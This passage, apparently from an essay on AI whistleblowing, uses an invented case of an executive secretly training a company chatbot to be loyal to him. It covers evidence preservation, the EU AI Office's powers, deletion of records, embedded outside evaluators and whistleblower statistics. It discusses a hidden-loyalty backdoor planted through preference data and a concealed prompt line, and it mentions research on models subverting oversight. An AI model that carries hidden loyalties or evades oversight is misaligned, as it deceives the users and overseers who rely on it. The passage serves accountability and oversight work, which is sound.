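A lawyer can start with a preservation demand, a letter telling the company to keep particular records because a claim is likely. American companies must keep relevant evidence once they reasonably expect a lawsuit. Although the letter is not a court order, a company that has received it would have difficulty denying that it expected a lawsuit. This early notice matters for logs because many systems delete them automatically after a month or two.

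But sending the letter also alerts whoever ordered the manipulation. If the letter includes a run identifier that only four people could have known, it also comes close to identifying the engineer. A lawyer who distrusts the company's leadership may prefer to approach an agency first.

The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents, written answers and testimony from a company it is investigating, and the SEC can issue subpoenas in a formal investigation. Both can ask a court to enforce their demands. Under the Stored Communications Act, government investigators can also tell an outside provider that stores the company's messages to preserve them for 90 days, and can renew that for another 90. They can do this without contacting the AI company first, so its executives may have no chance to delete those copies.

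No agency has to act on a tip, however. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, report that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and that only 47 whistleblowers received awards. They cite criticism that the programme has 30 to 50 staff, which would mean roughly 500 or more tips a year for each of them. An official with that workload is more likely to pursue a tip that already specifies what evidence to demand.

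A private claimant normally has to sue before getting any documents, and may also have to survive a motion to dismiss first. Pointers help at this stage because a complaint alleging fraud must say who did what, when and how. They also help in discovery, because a judge can more easily grant a request for two named checkpoints than a request for all the company's training records.

Discovery also avoids the need to store a terabyte of the company's model. The judge can limit access to the lawyers and their experts, and have the experts test the checkpoints on the company's computers. The US immunity still requires the engineer's lawyer to file the concealed line and the file locations under seal.

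If the company sold the chatbot to a federal agency, a False Claims Act suit may be the best route, because the government can investigate while the complaint stays sealed for at least 60 days. The whistleblower must give the government substantially all the material evidence they possess, but this can consist of notes and memories.

### The AI Office's powers

In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and that summer's amendments left its powers in place. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the documentation a supplier has to keep and any further information needed to check compliance. If an engineer told officials which run to look at, they could ask for its log.

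Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model itself, through its ordinary interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. The Office can do this to check compliance only if the documents were insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. So in an ordinary compliance case, the company would learn of the inquiry before anyone outside tested its model.

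A company that refuses either demand, or answers with incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

The Office must connect its request to a possible breach of the Act or a systemic risk, which is hard if the chatbot merely flatters an executive. The company might also argue that Article 92 covers the model it sells but not an older, unreleased checkpoint. The Office could reply that the checkpoint is "additional information" under Article 91, but no court appears to have ruled on this.

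Neither article mentions surprise inspections or orders to freeze files. The Office may have stronger powers over the chatbot as a finished product, because Article 75 treats the Office as a market surveillance authority when one company supplies both the model and the system built on it. EU product law lets such authorities inspect without warning.

### If leadership deletes the evidence

These methods all depend on the company keeping the files. If the chief executive ordered the manipulation and hears about the complaint, somebody could delete the concealed line, the messages, the 2,000 preference examples and the earlier checkpoint in an afternoon.

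Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison under section 1519 of Title 18, even if the investigation has not yet begun. Congress passed this law in 2002, after staff at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client Enron. The law does not cover purely private lawsuits. In those cases, if a company failed to take reasonable steps to keep electronic evidence and nobody can recover it, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge can also tell the jury to presume that the lost files were unfavourable to the company, or decide the whole case against it, but only after finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence.

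These penalties are severe, but they probably deter people least when they are most needed, because an executive who thinks nobody outside knows a file exists may see deletion as the safer choice. Intent is also hard to prove. The Supreme Court overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had not required the jury to find that the firm knew it was doing wrong.

Some of the evidence is hard to destroy. Deleting the 2,000 examples does not remove their effect from the model's weights. To remove it, the company would have to retrain the chatbot or return to an older version, and either would leave new records. Beri and Baker found that the wrongdoing was ongoing in 80 per cent of their cases. In the cases where they knew when it ended, it had typically lasted about three years. An investigator who arrives months later may still find the manipulated model in use.

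The system prompt and the messages are tiny, and the people accused may control them. Once they are gone, the engineer has only their own account to set against the company's. This is the best argument for copying them, and the judge in *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings* left it open.

Fear of deletion alone should not excuse copying files, because any employee can claim it and an NDA would then protect very little. The company will ask why a preservation demand would not have worked. The engineer needs a concrete answer, such as a message thread set to delete itself after 30 days, or proof that the person who added the line could also erase it. Even that would not justify copying the later checkpoint while the company is still running that model for its customers. The engineer could note the earlier checkpoint's hash and location and press an official to demand it quickly.

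### Evaluators inside the company

Some companies now have outside evaluators working in their offices, who could look at a file before anyone deletes it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, the non-profit that had investigated the escape of OpenAI's agents. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

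Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Сизов (2026) reports these terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news article that quotes the company's announcement.

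Redactions can still remove a great deal. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than those categories. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

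This is still better than METR's earlier terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the access falls short of the promise but considers the partners credible and the investigations valuable.

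Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually detailed terms. For six weeks from early December 2026, its staff can use a handful of models, read their raw reasoning, and review selected alignment evaluations and many transcripts from training and testing. OpenAI can ask for non-public information to be redacted, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, with limited access to training, evaluations and internal deployment, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

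Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to subvert oversight, and Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception, but neither has said it will look for loyalty to an executive. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model miss problems that arise earlier in development. An engineer could tell an evaluator which earlier stage to examine.

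The US immunity does not clearly cover that tip, because evaluators are not government officials and most are not lawyers. The argument that an evaluator is an indirect route to an official would be weak if the evaluator reports only to the company and the public. Consent is a better argument, since a company that encourages staff to talk to evaluators has agreed to a good deal of disclosure. The company could still say that it never agreed to this particular disclosure, and Tomek Korbak's account of his dismissal from OpenAI points to that risk.

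The safest tip is probably a short one in which the engineer suggests that the evaluator request a certain run log, without handing over or quoting anything. Transluce has said it will report publicly what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so even a refusal would leave a record. The unredacted report goes to a board committee, which helps if the chief executive is the suspect.

### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

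Beri and Baker studied 30 cases from between 1978 and 2020, picked at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, and about the same share were insiders. People with that knowledge can usually tell an investigator where to look. Beri and Baker did not count how many whistleblowers brought documents.

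Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83 per cent eventually reported to someone outside it. Reporting internally first is understandable, but it is dangerous if the leadership is responsible, because it gives them time to delete files.

Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied suffered retaliation. (The figures are ranges because some facts were unavailable.) Employers unjustly dismissed 20 to 30 per cent. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57 per cent and helped those of 17 to 30 per cent. Only four people sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two later lost it.

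The sample contains only famous cases in which the whistleblower got attention. It leaves out people whose unsupported stories were ignored, so it cannot show whether documents make success more likely. Beri and Baker acknowledge that famous whistleblowers are also less likely to be anonymous. They recommend that an AI whistleblower office accept anonymous reports through a lawyer or an online platform, and that it advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation.

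### Proposals for secure disclosure

Encode's guide mentions Psst.org, which offers whistleblowers a secure system for depositing information. The US immunity would cover a deposit only if it went to a lawyer in confidence.

To help countries check one another's compliance with rules on AI, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that employees of AI developers regularly visit a building secured by the verifier, the body that does the checking, where they could report violations. Employees may not be able to report safely from the company's own offices or computers, because the company can watch the offices and tamper with the computers. If every relevant employee has to go and all the visits are equally long, the company cannot tell who reported something.

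During a visit, an employee could describe a suspected violation and say where to investigate, but could hand over models, data or code only through technology that keeps them confidential. The employee could also check what the company had told the verifier. The company would load its declarations onto a computer, and the employee would read the relevant ones while representatives of both sides supervised out of sight of the screen. The verifier could take away a hash of these declarations to confirm that they matched those the company had made elsewhere.

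The engineer in the invented case could use such a visit without copying anything. If the company's list of training data left out the batch of 2,000 examples, the engineer could tell the verifier and give the run identifier. The verifier could then investigate a specific false statement, and the company would not know whose visit had exposed it.

Baker and colleagues designed this scheme for agreements between governments, and nobody appears to have tried it at an AI company. They admit that a company could defeat it by confining a violation to a few loyal people. The scheme relies on large AI projects needing hundreds of staff. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, for example, lists 287 contributors, but giving a model a hidden loyalty takes far fewer people. In the invented case, an executive and one obedient colleague did it, and the engineer found out only by chance.
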